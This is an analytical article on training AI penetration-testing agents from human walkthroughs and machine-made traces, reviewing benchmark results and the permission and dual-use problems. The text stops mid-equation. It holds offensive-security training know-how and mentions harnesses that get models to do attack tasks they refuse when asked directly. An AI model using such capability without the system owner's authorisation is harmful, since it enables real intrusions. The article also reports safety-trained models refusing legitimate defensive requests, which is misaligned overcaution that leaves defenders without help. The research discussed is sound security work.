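# Training offensive security agents on the work of human red teamers, and the dual-use risks

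## What it means to train an agent on a red teamer's work

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Companies and public bodies commission these tests from security professionals, who use the methods of real intruders and then tell the owner what to repair. A red teamer is a professional who imitates an attacker on the owner's behalf. NIST, the US standards agency, includes permission in its glossary definition of a *red team*, which describes people "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack".

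Since 2023, researchers have tried to automate parts of this work with agents, which are language models that use tools, read the results and choose their next step. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, found two papers on the subject from 2023 and 37 from 2025. Some of these agents learn from records of how skilled people break into systems, and the same records could be used to train an agent that works for a criminal.

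### Permission

NIST's 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* divides a penetration test into four phases. In planning, the parties set goals and rules, and management approves the test in writing. In discovery, the tester gathers information about the target and checks what runs there against lists of known weaknesses. In the attack phase, the tester tries to exploit the suspected weaknesses to confirm that they are real, and often returns to discovery with any new access. Reporting happens alongside the other three phases. Testers usually keep written logs as they work, and at the end they describe the weaknesses, rate the risk and recommend fixes.

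A criminal could carry out the discovery and attack phases in exactly the same way. A log may record that an account opened a file at two in the morning, but the owner's consent is in a separate contract. Whether the access is legal depends on that consent. Under section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by trying to gain access they know is unauthorised. The US Department of Justice charges a person with access "without authorization" under the main federal computer-crime statute only if they lacked authorisation at the time.

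Working out who can consent to a test takes effort. PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, part of a standard that practising testers wrote, tells testers to verify before they start that the client owns every target. A client cannot consent for an outside company that hosts its servers, so the tester needs that company's permission too. The laws of the country where the servers are may further limit the test.

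A case in Iowa shows what can happen when the parties disagree about what was authorised. In September 2019 a county sheriff arrested two testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, who had entered a courthouse at night and set off the alarm. The state court administration had hired their employer to test its buildings, and KrebsOnSecurity (2020), a security news site, reported that the men carried a letter of authorisation. However, the sheriff thought they had broken a contractual ban on forcing doors, and one official named in the letter doubted that they had permission for physical break-ins at all. Their employer's chief executive later said the firm had not understood which buildings belonged to the state and which to the county. Prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2020. De Mercurio and Wynn (2026), in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County*, maintain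 that officers had already checked their authorisation and told them they were free to go. The defendants in their lawsuit agreed to pay them $600,000, according to Diaz (2026), in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*. Even a perfect recording of the two men opening the door would not have settled whether they were allowed to, and the same difficulty applies to recordings of break-ins to computers.

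### Traces and walkthroughs

A trace is a step-by-step record of what a tester saw and did during an attempt, and sometimes why. The example here is from an invented test of two servers at a small library.

| What the tester saw | What the tester did | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The client's list names two servers, but a third machine answers at a neighbouring address | Left it alone and asked the client about it | It is not on the list and may belong to someone else |
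| The first server shows a login page and little more | Looked for known faults for twenty minutes, found none, moved on | The second server looked more promising |
| The second server announces a version of its file-sharing program that is several years old | Looked the version up in a public database of faults | Old versions often have published faults |
| The database lists a serious fault | Asked the administrator whether the library had installed the repair | The server holds live records, and a trial could crash it |
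| The administrator finds that the repair is missing | Reported the fault and recommended an update | The client can act on it the same day |

Software can log the tester's actions automatically, but the reasons for them are recorded only if somebody writes them down. The most careful decision in the example, to leave the third machine alone, would barely show in an automatic log because it was a decision not to act.

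Most public material is less detailed than this. It consists largely of walkthroughs, written accounts of how someone solved a practice target, usually published by the solver. Many cover capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, deliberately vulnerable exercises that a player solves by retrieving a hidden string. Someone writing a walkthrough of the library test might report only that the second server runs an outdated program with a known fault, and would probably leave out the twenty minutes wasted on the first server.

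He and colleagues note that CTF players often write up their dead ends, although successful paths are still overrepresented in the archives. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) gathered thousands of CTF walkthroughs for *Cyber-Zero* and found that many held little beyond links to other sites, and that the task description was often missing. They discarded the shortest and used a language model to fill in missing details. The reasons for players' decisions are also hard to recover. For *Pen-Strategist* (2026), a human annotator worked through practice machines with the walkthroughs at hand and wrote down the reasoning behind each decision, which suggests that the walkthroughs did not supply it in a usable form.

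Walkthroughs probably leave out scope decisions because whoever publishes a practice target has already given everyone permission to attack it, so the solver has no boundary to check. A training set made only of walkthroughs would then contain thousands of break-ins and hardly any decisions to stop and ask.

### Copying an expert and learning by trial

Imitation learning means training a system to choose the action that a demonstrator chose in the same situation. Write hₜ for the history at step t, which is everything the tester had seen and done up to then, and aₜ for the action the tester took next. The model gives a probability to each action it might take, and these probabilities depend on its adjustable parameters, θ. Training searches for the θ that maximises

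Σₜ log p(aₜ | hₜ; θ)

added up over every step of every trace. The logarithm makes confident mistakes expensive. If the model gave the expert's action a probability of 0.9, the step costs it about 0.1. If it gave that action a probability of 0.01, the step costs about 4.6. With language models the usual method is supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example responses. The model writes its actions as text, so in practice the sum runs over fragments of words.

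The formula has no term for success. It penalizes the agent as much for favoring a sound alternative to the expert's move as for favoring a useless one, if the agent gives the expert's move the same low probability in both cases. It also gives the expert's bad habits the same weight as the expert's insights.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, with a reward for success. The model makes its own attempts, and training adjusts θ to maximise the average total reward they earn. This suits computer break-ins because a program can often check whether an attempt worked. However, someone must build practice systems and reset them after each attempt. The model must also succeed occasionally from the start, since otherwise it earns no reward to learn from. Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, therefore trained a small model first by imitation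 and then by reinforcement learning. Its task was to get from an ordinary account on a Linux machine to full administrator control.

They added the second stage because of distribution shift. An expert's traces cover only the situations the expert got into, but once the trained model acts alone, its own earlier actions decide what it faces next, and a small mistake can lead to a state the expert never showed. Suppose the library tester always typed the server's address correctly. If the model mistypes it once, it gets an error message that appears in no trace and has no example of how to respond. Walkthroughs that leave out many of the dead ends make this worse, because they lose examples of an expert recovering. Normann and colleagues also point out that a demonstrator who already knows the solution may take steps that a learner could not work out from what is visible. Someone writing up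 an exercise they have solved is in that position.

Even a low error rate per step makes failure likely over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time has about a 40% chance (0.97^30) of finishing a 30-step task in which any mistake is fatal. Over 60 steps, the chance falls to 16%. To finish the 30-step task nine times in ten, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.6% of the time.

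This arithmetic assumes that every mistake is fatal and that a mistake at one step doesn't make one at the next more or less likely. Real attempts break both assumptions. An agent that notices a failed command and tries again does better than the 40% figure. Errors also cluster. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) examined 200 traces of failed attempts and found agents that completed single stages of an attack, then lost track of what they had learned before the next stage began. The 40% figure helps explain why long tasks are hard, but it is a poor forecast for any particular agent.

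In the Linux experiment, the small model succeeded in 40.8% of runs before training, 79.2% after imitation and 93.3% after reinforcement learning, so most of the gain came from imitation. All the remaining failures involved one family of weaknesses that the researchers had deliberately kept out of training. The small model learned from the traces of a larger language model rather than a human, so the result supports imitation as a first stage but doesn't show whether human traces would work better or worse.

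All such comparisons are affected by the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, runs its commands and records what happens. Normann and colleagues warn that when the harness differs between training and testing, a failure may reflect the mismatch more than the model's skill. Human traces raise this problem from the start, because a person clicks through windows and remembers earlier jobs, and someone has to translate that into actions the harness offers.

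### Why the same traces are dual use

Developers want expert traces because a model can have a good deal of security knowledge and still fail at the work. He et al. cite a study of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which answered 87.83% of multiple-choice questions about CTF topics correctly but solved 19.5% of CTF tasks. Newer models do far better at the tasks, but the gap illustrates why traces are useful. A trace shows which piece of knowledge an expert used, when they used it, and what they tried after it failed. Such traces are scarce, so some groups now collect logs from practitioners at work.

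The case for training on red teamers' work is clearest for small models. Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model from Anthropic, solved every run of the Linux exercises without any of the researchers' training. But a client that uses a hosted model has to send details of its own weaknesses to an outside company, and Normann and colleagues estimate that each success with Opus cost about 83 times as much as with their small model. They built theirs from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. A hospital can keep such a model inside its own network, but a criminal can also run one on a private machine, where no company can see what it does or shut off access.

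Traces are therefore dual use, meaning that they serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. The permission behind a trace covered one client's machines for an agreed period and does not extend to a model trained on the trace. In the UK, section 3A of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to supply an article believing that it is likely to help someone commit a computer offence, and "article" includes "any program or data held in electronic form". A file of traces seems to fit that description, though guilt still depends on what the supplier intends or believes.

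Judging each request by its wording does not solve the problem. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Models with safety training systematically refused legitimate defensive requests containing terms that attackers also use. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that asking users for their purpose helps little, because malicious users can hide it.

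It is less clear how much danger the traces add. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, reviewed 274 papers and concluded that many red-teaming agents have capabilities an attacker could use. They attributed the offensive power to the software around the model (the harness), since the model often refuses the same task when asked directly. If they are right, guarding traces while publishing harnesses would protect less than it appears to. But the papers they reviewed rely heavily on OpenAI's GPT models, and the finding may not hold for an open-weight model retrained on break-ins.

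### Kinds of evidence

The relevant quantity is uplift, or what a tool lets someone do beyond what they could do without it. Few sources measure it directly.

Training experiments give the most direct evidence of what traces contribute. A researcher tests a model before and after training, and the difference shows the effect of training on those tests. To attribute any gain to human expertise, the researcher would also have to train the same model on machine-made traces of the same tasks and compare the results. Practitioners' logs show how professionals divide work with an AI tool, which no exercise can show. However, the people who agree to share their logs may not be typical, and a log does not show how the same job would have gone without the tool.

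Benchmarks and cyber ranges (isolated networks for practising or testing attacks and defences) give every agent the same task, which makes scores comparable. But someone has planted a weakness for the agent to find, and often nobody is defending the system. He et al. add that an agent trained on walkthroughs from a competition may score well on that competition's challenges because it is familiar with the format.

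For defenders, the useful figures are the number of faults found and, especially, the number repaired. For attackers, incident reports can show that an intruder used an AI system in a real attack, but they cover only attacks that somebody detected and chose to publish, and they seldom show whether the intruder would have succeeded without it. A controlled uplift study tests this by giving the tool to some participants and withholding it from others, but the groups are small, the tasks are artificial and the results become outdated as models improve. Company policies and laws set out who is supposed to get access to a model or a dataset, but judging whether they work requires a record of people trying to get round them.

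## Experiments that train on human demonstrations

Researchers trained attack agents on demonstrations before language models could do any offensive security work. These early agents were small programs that practised on simulated networks and chose actions from a fixed list. Their results are now mostly of historical interest, but they raised the question of how much of an "expert demonstration" comes from an expert, which later experiments haven't settled.

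### Demonstrations in simulated networks

*Modeling Penetration Testing with Reinforcement Learning Using Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Zennaro and Erdődi, 2020) treats simplified CTF challenges as games. The learning agent kept a table that estimated the reward for each available action in each situation it had met. It received a small penalty for every action and a large reward for finding the flag, and it started with no information about what the actions did. In the easiest challenge, the best plan was to scan the server and then attack the one weak point the scan revealed. The agent needed almost 200 attempts to learn those two steps.

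The researchers tried demonstrations on a harder challenge, a server with several services and more than two million possible situations. They gave three learners 100, 200 or 500 demonstrations of successful play, let each one practise for another 100 attempts, and compared their average rewards with those of a learner that learned only by trial and error. The unaided learner needed almost 2,000 attempts to match the one that had seen 100 demonstrations, and its entire training run of 100,000 attempts to match the one that had seen 500.

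Counting practice as well as demonstrations, 200 pieces of experience were as effective as about 2,000 in the first comparison, and 600 were as effective as 100,000 in the second. The second ratio is probably so large partly because the unaided learner improved slowly after its first few thousand attempts. All the learners remained far from the best possible reward.

The demonstrations do not seem to come from human players. Zennaro and Erdődi describe them as representing "a hypothetical human red team player", and every one ends in success. The experiment therefore measures how much an agent gains from seeing good play. Demonstrations by real people would include mistakes, which might make them less helpful, or more helpful by showing how to recover.

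The target also did not change while the learner studied it. A separate challenge added a defender who could notice a scan and move the vulnerable service elsewhere. When the defender noticed every scan, the learner could do no better than guess. The researchers did not try demonstrations against this defender, so the large savings were shown only on an undefended server.

*GAIL-PT* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2022) used demonstrations less directly, through generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL addresses distribution shift by letting the agent act for itself and grading how closely its behaviour resembles the expert's. The grading is done by a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish the expert's pairs of situations and actions from the agent's. The agent earns more reward when the discriminator classifies its actions as the expert's. As the agent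 improves, the discriminator must detect subtler differences.

Suppose that a situation s and an action a together make up a share p_E of the expert's record and a share p_A of the agent's. The best possible discriminator would estimate the probability that the pair came from the expert as

D(s, a) = p_E(s, a) / (p_E(s, a) + p_A(s, a))

If the pair makes up 6% of the expert's record and 2% of the agent's, D is 0.75, and training pushes the agent to take that action more often. Once the two shares are equal for every pair, D is always 0.5, which means the discriminator can only guess and the agent imitates the expert perfectly. As in plain imitation, the formula has no term for success. In their simulated networks, Chen and colleagues added the discriminator's score to an ordinary reward for reaching the target.

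Chen and colleagues trained their agent to imitate another program. They write in their abstract that they collected the expert knowledge "manually", but in the method section they describe automatic collection. A model that had already learned by trial and error attacked the target, and software saved its steps whenever it gained full control. They explain that collecting rules from human security experts is usually difficult and expensive. Their small simulated network had only one best route, so they enlarged the expert dataset by repeating that route.

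The test measured how long each learner took to exploit 11 kinds of vulnerable service on a single practice machine. Adding the discriminator cut the older algorithm's time by 46.1%. The newer algorithm took 17.1% less time without the discriminator, and 55.7% less with it, than the older algorithm took without it, so the discriminator cut the newer algorithm's time by about 47%. Some of these gains may come from having seen the answers, because the expert data were steps saved from successful attacks on the same machine. More expert data helped up to about 55,000 steps, after which the improvement was too slight to justify the extra training time.

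Imitation learning experiments often use a program as the expert. According to *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024), demonstrations usually come from agents trained by reinforcement learning, and researchers who record themselves may not demonstrate the best solution. In this literature, "expert" often means only the person or program that the learner imitates.

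### Public walkthroughs

Language models made it possible to train directly on walkthroughs, because they can read the text and write their own commands. A program that picks from a menu can't learn from a walkthrough until somebody translates it into menu choices. He and colleagues list an early example from 2024, a small model called Cipher. Its developers fine-tuned it on 300 walkthroughs, and it matched a general-purpose model ten times its size.

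Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) report the most informative experiment of this kind in *Pentest-R1*. They started with a small open-weight model (8 billion parameters) and more than 500 public walkthroughs of practice machines, which they divided into about 14,000 steps. Each step contains a command, its output, and a "thought" that explains the choice of command.

The commands and outputs came from the walkthroughs. For the thoughts, the researchers had another language model infer a plausible reason for each command, and people then proofread the result. These inferred reasons can be sensible without being what the expert thought. In the invented library test described earlier, the tester turned to the second server after wasting twenty minutes on the first. A model given only the move to the second server might write that file-sharing programs are often out of date, which is a fair reason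 to look there but not this tester's reason. A proofreader can remove a thought that contradicts the command but can't check whether a plausible one matches what the tester was thinking.

Training had two stages. In the first, the model saw the record of an attempt up to some point and proposed several next steps. Commands closer to the expert's earned more reward. In the second, the model attempted CTF challenges and earned reward for working commands, and the most for finding the flag. For comparison, the researchers trained another version by supervised fine-tuning on the walkthroughs, which teaches the model to copy them.

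They tested every version on two benchmarks, AutoPenBench (33 penetration-testing tasks) and Cybench (40 tasks from professional CTF competitions). A task counted as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of three tries.

| Training | AutoPenBench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 3.0% (1 task) | 7.5% (3 tasks) |
| Copying the walkthroughs | 3.0% (1 task) | 7.5% (3 tasks) |
| Reward for matching the expert's commands | 9.1% (3 tasks) | 12.5% (5 tasks) |
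| Practice on challenges | 9.1% (3 tasks) | 10.0% (4 tasks) |
| Reward for matching, then practice | 24.2% (8 tasks) | 15.0% (6 tasks) |

The fully trained model solved eight AutoPenBench tasks (24.2%), compared with seven (21.2%) for GPT-4o and nine (27.3%) for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. With gaps of only one task, the ranking could easily have come out differently. Newer commercial models have long since overtaken both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

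The best way to estimate what the walkthroughs contributed is to compare the model that only practised with the model that studied walkthroughs before practising. Studying first raised the number of solved tasks from three to eight on AutoPenBench and from four to six on Cybench. The gain of two tasks could be luck, but the gain of five is less likely to be. The comparison estimates the effect of the whole first stage, which also included machine-written thoughts and practice in answering in the right format. Kong and colleagues did not train a model on machine-made traces of the same targets, so it is unknown how much of the gain depended on the commands having come from people.

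Practice seems mainly to have taught the model to complete whole tasks. On AutoPenBench, the fully trained model solved eight tasks, while the model that had only learned to match commands solved three, even though they completed similar shares of the subtasks into which the benchmark divides its tasks (33.4% and 33.8%, respectively). The scoring may partly explain this, because an agent that reaches the goal by an unlisted route gets no credit for the listed subtasks. The fully trained model also wrote 31% less text than the base model on Cybench, which fits the researchers' view that it reached solutions more directly.

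### Why plain copying added little

The model trained to copy the walkthroughs solved as many tasks as the base model but made less progress on the ones it failed. Its share of completed subtasks fell from 29.7% to 23.7% on AutoPenBench and from 28.4% to 20.0% on Cybench. The same walkthroughs improved the model when the researchers rewarded it for matching the expert's commands, so they evidently contained useful information that the model learned poorly by copying.

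The reconstructed thoughts may be part of the reason. A model that learns by copying has to reproduce the whole example, including the thought invented by another language model. Under the reward scheme, the model had to write a thought before each command, but the wording did not affect the reward, so it could reason in its own way towards what the expert had done. Copying therefore trained the model in large part on the machine-written part of the data, while the reward scheme trained it mainly on the human part. Kong and colleagues did not test this explanation.

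The base model had also probably seen many public walkthroughs in its original training text, in which case training on them again would teach it little. *Pen-Strategist* also found only a marginal improvement from supervised fine-tuning, and suggests that the training moved the model too far from its starting point. The model then fits the training examples too closely, gives less varied answers and copes worse with new cases.

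Other experiments found large gains from fine-tuning. Normann and colleagues nearly doubled their small Linux model's success rate by training it to imitate examples, though the examples came from a larger model doing the same narrow task. *xOffense* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, for penetration testing. The model's score on AutoPenBench rose from 30.30% (10 tasks) to 72.72% (24 tasks), and its score on the benchmark's "real-world" tasks rose from 27.27% to 54.54%.

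These scores cannot be compared with those of Kong and colleagues, who also tested the untrained Qwen3-32B on AutoPenBench. In their tests it scored 12.1%, or 9.1% when it reasoned at length before answering. Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model, scored 30.30% in *xOffense* and 6.1% in *Pentest-R1*. Reported scores for the same model therefore differ by a factor of two and a half to five, which is as large as the effect of most training. The harness is the most likely cause, since *xOffense* divides the work among several cooperating agents. Comparisons between a trained and an untrained model within the same paper are more reliable.

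The Pentest-R1 researchers tested copying alone, and practice after training with the reward for matching, but they did not test practice after copying. According to *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, newer work usually uses copying to give the learner a start that other training then improves. Normann and colleagues used it that way. The Pentest-R1 result is evidence against relying on copying alone, but it leaves open whether copying would have been a good first stage.

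### Annotated practice machines

*Pen-Strategist*, by researchers mostly at the University of Sydney, put more effort into recording reasons. Annotators covered 40 practice machines and recorded the strategy at each point, the next step, and an explanation of both. Doing this for every machine was impractical, so the researchers gave some of the finished examples to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which converted the walkthroughs of another 200 machines into the same format without attacking anything itself.

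The full dataset has 2,165 records, or about nine per machine. That is fewer than in the Pentest-R1 data because each record covers a strategic decision, which may take several commands to carry out. The researchers checked the format of every record and compared a tenth of them with the original walkthroughs, and found no significant errors.

People worked out how to break into all 240 machines and wrote the walkthroughs, but annotators explained the reasoning for only 40 of them, and they already knew which route would work. They were explaining choices that had already turned out well, whereas a tester who doesn't know which of two servers is weak has to weigh how long each might take. The researchers describe Claude Code's work on the other 200 machines as pure conversion, but it presumably had to supply a reason wherever a walkthrough gave none. The researchers do not report results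 for a model trained on the 40 annotated machines alone, so it is unclear whether the annotations helped.

They used the records to train an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. The model reads a summary of the attempt so far and proposes a strategy with an explanation. A separate language model (GPT-4o) judges how similar the proposal is to the recorded one, and greater similarity earns more reward. On 40 machines held out of training, the average similarity score rose from 0.39 to 0.73 for strategies, the 87% improvement they report in the abstract, and from 0.45 to 0.71 for explanations. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best of the commercial models they tried, scored 0.65 for strategies and 0.72 for explanations.

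These scores call for a good deal of caution. The same judge applied the same criteria in training and in the test, so the model may partly have learned what this judge scores highly. A sound strategy that differs from the walkthrough's gets a low score. Claude Code also prepared the reference answers for 30 of the 40 test machines, which may have favoured the Claude models in the comparison.

The researchers also tested the models on 20 CTF challenges, making five attempts per challenge with each model. The harness was the same throughout, and only the model planning the attack changed. The untrained model succeeded in 5 of its 100 attempts, GPT-5 in 13 and the trained model in 17. The untrained model solved 5 of the challenges at least once, and the trained model solved 11. This is the best evidence in the paper that the training worked, because the harness stayed the same and the judge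 had no part in deciding success.

The gain on whole practice machines was smaller than the headline figure suggests. The researchers replaced GPT-5 with their own model as the planner in three existing harnesses and tested them on six new machines. They report that the share of completed subtasks rose by 47.5% on average. In a closer study of one harness on three of these machines, each with six or seven subtasks, the trained model completed about two-thirds of a subtask more per run than the original planner on every machine. A separate small model that chooses which tools to use added a further gain of slightly less than half a subtask.

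No run in that closer study seems to have ended in full control of a machine. The researchers list nine failures for each version of the system, which would be every run if each version tried each of the three machines three times. Wrong strategies accounted for four of the failures with the original planner and two with the trained one. The trained planner did better, but other problems then stopped its attempts.

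Twelve security professionals also ranked strategies from GPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and the trained model for five scenarios each, without knowing which model wrote which strategy. The trained model came first more often than Claude by 3.4 percentage points, or about two rankings out of 60. The researchers interpret this as a clear preference for their model. With so few rankings, it looks more like a tie with Claude, though both did much better than GPT-5. Even a tie is notable because a company can run the trained model on a single graphics processor without sending anyone details of its network.

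### Practice targets and real engagements

Nearly all the human material in these experiments comes from practice machines. On a real network, as He and colleagues point out, a tester has to find the weak machine among many secure ones, often combine several weaknesses, and work around defences that respond. A professional may also find nothing serious and have to decide when to stop, but people rarely publish walkthroughs of machines they failed to enter.

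The Pen-Strategist dataset is lopsided in the same way. Gathering information and exploiting weaknesses make up about 61% of the strategies. Only 76 records cover moving from one machine to another, and 63 cover keeping access after gaining it. The researchers consider this distribution realistic. It may be for single practice machines, but much of the work in a company network involves moving between machines.

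The dataset also has no way to record a decision about scope, such as the library tester's decision to leave a machine alone. Every next step must be one of nine types. The most common type, exploiting a weakness, makes up more than a third of the steps. The only type that mentions permission is ending the task and asking to write the report.

Some evidence suggests that the skills carry over from one kind of exercise to another. The Pen-Strategist model learned from whole practice machines and improved on separate CTF challenges. Its score on multiple-choice questions about CTF topics also rose from 72.38% to 85.71%. The "real-world" tasks in AutoPenBench are a little more realistic because they use faults from real software, but they still run on practice servers that nobody is defending. None of these experiments tested a trained model on a client's live network.

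*Pen-Strategist* identifies no potential risks to society in its ethics statement, and notes that its data came from public practice platforms. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's case for the model's usefulness, because any strategy that works on a client's network should also work on a victim's.

### The shortage of first-hand traces

Few studies train on first-hand traces, which testers make while working, before they know how the attempt will end. A survey by He and colleagues covers 81 papers, nearly all published between 2023 and June 2026. Fewer than a dozen describe systems that the researchers trained, and the survey describes none of those systems as trained on recordings of live engagements. The 40 annotated machines in *Pen-Strategist* come closest, but their annotators were following someone else's solution.

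The published experiments show that training on walkthroughs can improve a small model if the training method is suitable. They can't show whether training on a working red teamer's own record, including the leads they abandoned, would improve it more.

Some researchers may not think demonstrations are worth collecting. The field has shifted from imitation to training on rewards that a program can check, according to He and colleagues. They argue that an agent trained on demonstrations can learn only techniques that human testers already know, and they credit reward-trained agents with finding undocumented ones. Zennaro and Erdődi warned in 2020 that demonstrations make a learner less likely to discover strategies unlike a human's. But the Pentest-R1 results suggest that demonstrations and rewards work better together, at least for a small model that rarely succeeds unaided.

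Cost is a more practical obstacle. Walkthroughs are free, and a language model can expand them cheaply, as in Zhuo and colleagues' *Cyber-Zero*. A first-hand trace takes hours of a professional's time. If it comes from a real engagement, it may also list weaknesses the client has not yet fixed, so the client has good reason to keep it private.

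## Experiments that replace the human demonstrator with a machine

A language model can also produce the demonstrations. It costs less than a professional and can work on machines that don't belong to a client. Three projects have trained small open-weight models on traces made this way, each using less human material than the one before.

### Acting out the walkthroughs

*Cyber-Zero* only partly replaces the human demonstrator. Its researchers, from Amazon and Monash University, started with 6,188 public walkthroughs of CTF challenges and had language models act them out. One model played a contestant and was given only the description of the challenge. Another played the contestant's computer and made up a response to every command. This second model also had the walkthrough, so it could approximate how the real system would have behaved and give the contestant a hint.

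The aim was to restore the mistakes, error messages and changes of course that walkthroughs leave out. The session records include these because the contestant doesn't know the solution and has to respond to its own errors. The researchers kept only the sessions that ended with the correct flag. They report that the contestant struggled to find flags without hints, so the route to each solution still came largely from a person, while a machine supplied the detours and the reasoning.

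Zhuo and colleagues trained several models on 9,464 of these sessions by supervised fine-tuning, excluding walkthroughs from the competitions that supplied the test. The test had 323 challenges written for school students, university students and professionals. The largest Qwen3 model (32 billion parameters) solved 71 of them (22.0%) before fine-tuning and 108 (33.4%) after, a gain of 11.4 points. The abstract reports a gain of 13.1 points from a starting score of 20.3%, but 11.4 is probably right, because the paper's conclusion gives that figure and the same team's next paper also uses 22.0% as the starting score.

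Copying worked in Cyber-Zero, although copying walkthroughs had added nothing in the Pentest-R1 experiment. The detours may explain the difference, but Cyber-Zero also covered many more targets and wrote its sessions in the format of the test harness. The amount of training data clearly mattered. A model with 14 billion parameters scored 60.4% on the school-level test before training, 58.2% after training on a tenth of the challenges, and 73.6% after training on all of them. One human solution can also yield several useful traces, since acting out each walkthrough three times instead of once raised the same model's score on the university-level test from 5.7% (11 challenges) to 9.9% (19 challenges).

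### Attempts on working challenges

Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, used real computers instead of the imaginary one. They rebuilt 658 CTF challenges as working practice systems, let two open-weight models attempt them, and had a program check the flags. The models solved 274. The researchers then trained models on 486 of the successful attempts, at most two per challenge, and tested them on the same 323 challenges.

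| Model size (parameters) | Untrained | Trained on 486 real attempts | Trained on 9,464 simulated sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 13.3% | 18.9% (+5.6 points) | 23.2% (+9.9 points) |
| 14 billion | 20.1% | 25.7% (+5.6 points) | 29.1% (+9.0 points) |
| 32 billion | 22.0% | 31.9% (+9.9 points) | 33.4% (+11.4 points) |

For the largest model, the two kinds of training differ by only five solved challenges, although CTF-Dojo used about a twentieth as many traces. Real responses may be more useful for training than invented ones, but the two projects also used different challenges and teachers, so this comparison can't establish the reason.

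The largest model also did slightly better overall than the two models it learned from, DeepSeek-V3 (30.3%) and Qwen3-Coder (24.5%). This is possible because it was trained only on their successes. But it solved 7 of the 40 professional-level challenges, while DeepSeek-V3 solved 11.

CTF-Dojo still relied on some human work, because the researchers found human-written walkthroughs for 150 of the challenges and gave them to the teacher models as hints. In a separate comparison of six models, the hints raised the average number of challenges solved from 168 to 217. The strongest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gained at least as much as the weakest. The researchers then removed the walkthrough text from the traces, and two of them checked a fifth of the traces for leftover text. The training data therefore contain no human writing, but human solutions influenced which challenges the teachers solved.

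*CTF-Dojo* calls walkthroughs "crucial for training", a stronger claim than this comparison supports. The comparison counts the challenges the teachers solved, and doesn't show how a student would do if trained only on attempts made without walkthroughs. Some of the benefit may also be achievable without people. Changing incidental details of the practice systems between attempts raised the number of challenges DeepSeek-V3 solved in four rounds from 156 to 217.

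### A controlled test on Linux machines

A model that improves on CTF challenges may have learned either a general skill or how to recognise particular types of puzzle. Normann and colleagues designed their Linux experiment to distinguish between the two. Their model, PrivEsc-LLM, has 4 billion parameters and is named after privilege escalation, the step from an ordinary account to full administrator control. They trained it without human traces or walkthroughs.

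A program generated the practice machines from ten families of weakness, such as reused passwords, and varied the names, passwords and file locations each time. The test used 12 fixed scenarios from earlier research, and the researchers kept the specific details of those scenarios out of the practice machines. They also chose between training designs using a separate set of generated machines, so they could not tune the model to the test. Each model attempted every scenario ten times, each time on a fresh copy of the machine and with a limit of 20 rounds. A program checked whether the model had gained control of the machine.

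The success rates given earlier (40.8%, then 79.2%, then 93.3%) each come from 120 of these runs. Ten of the twelve scenarios came from families the model had practised on. Another had no close counterpart in training, but the untrained model could already solve it. The last came from a family that the researchers had withheld from training.

PrivEsc-LLM succeeded in all 110 runs on the first 11 scenarios and in 2 of 10 on the withheld one, up from none of 10 after imitation alone. It spotted the relevant weakness in every failed run and usually got partway, but could not complete the attack in time. Gemma 4 31B, a larger open-weight model without this training, solved the withheld scenario every time. Normann and colleagues suggest that the small model had learned too little about this technology from its original training text, and that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model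 can already do.

One family and ten runs provide little evidence about unfamiliar weaknesses in general. But the contrast is large, so the 93.3% depends heavily on the mix of scenarios. If half of the 12 scenarios had come from withheld families as difficult as this one, the same model would have scored about 60%.

More practice through reinforcement learning did not solve the problem. Success on new machines from the familiar families peaked and then declined, while success on the training machines stayed high, because the model was adapting to the particular machines it practised on. The test also included no secure machines, so it could not measure whether the model would give up on one or report a weakness that wasn't there.

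In the earlier research that supplied the scenarios, a professional penetration tester with seven years of experience solved about 75% of them. PrivEsc-LLM's teacher model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, succeeded in 99.2% of its runs. The figures are not directly comparable, because the tester had only about five minutes per scenario but could use the internet and any tool. Even so, they cast doubt on the assumption that a person would have been a better demonstrator for this task.

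### Why the teacher did better without the answers

Normann and colleagues also tested which kinds of machine-generated traces make good training data. In one condition the teacher was given the solution to each practice machine, and in the other it had only the information the student would have. They also varied how much of the teacher's reasoning stayed in the trace. They trained the small model by imitation on 2,000 traces of each kind, then tested each version in 500 runs on new practice machines.

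| Reasoning kept in the trace | Teacher knew the solution | Teacher did not know it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 56.4% |
| Short | 60.2% | 58.2% |
| Full | 65.2% | 73.2% |

With full reasoning, the student trained by the teacher that lacked the solution scored 8 points higher, or 40 more successes in 500 runs. Luck in the test runs would rarely produce a gap that large. With short reasoning, the other teacher's student scored 2 points higher, which could easily be chance.

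The likely explanation is the problem raised earlier, that a student can't copy a choice that depends on something it can't see. Write h for what is visible, a for an action and z for the hidden solution. The teacher picks its action with probability p_T(a | h, z). The student never sees z, so the best it can do is average over the solutions that fit what it sees:

p_S(a | h) = Σ_z p(z | h) p_T(a | h, z)

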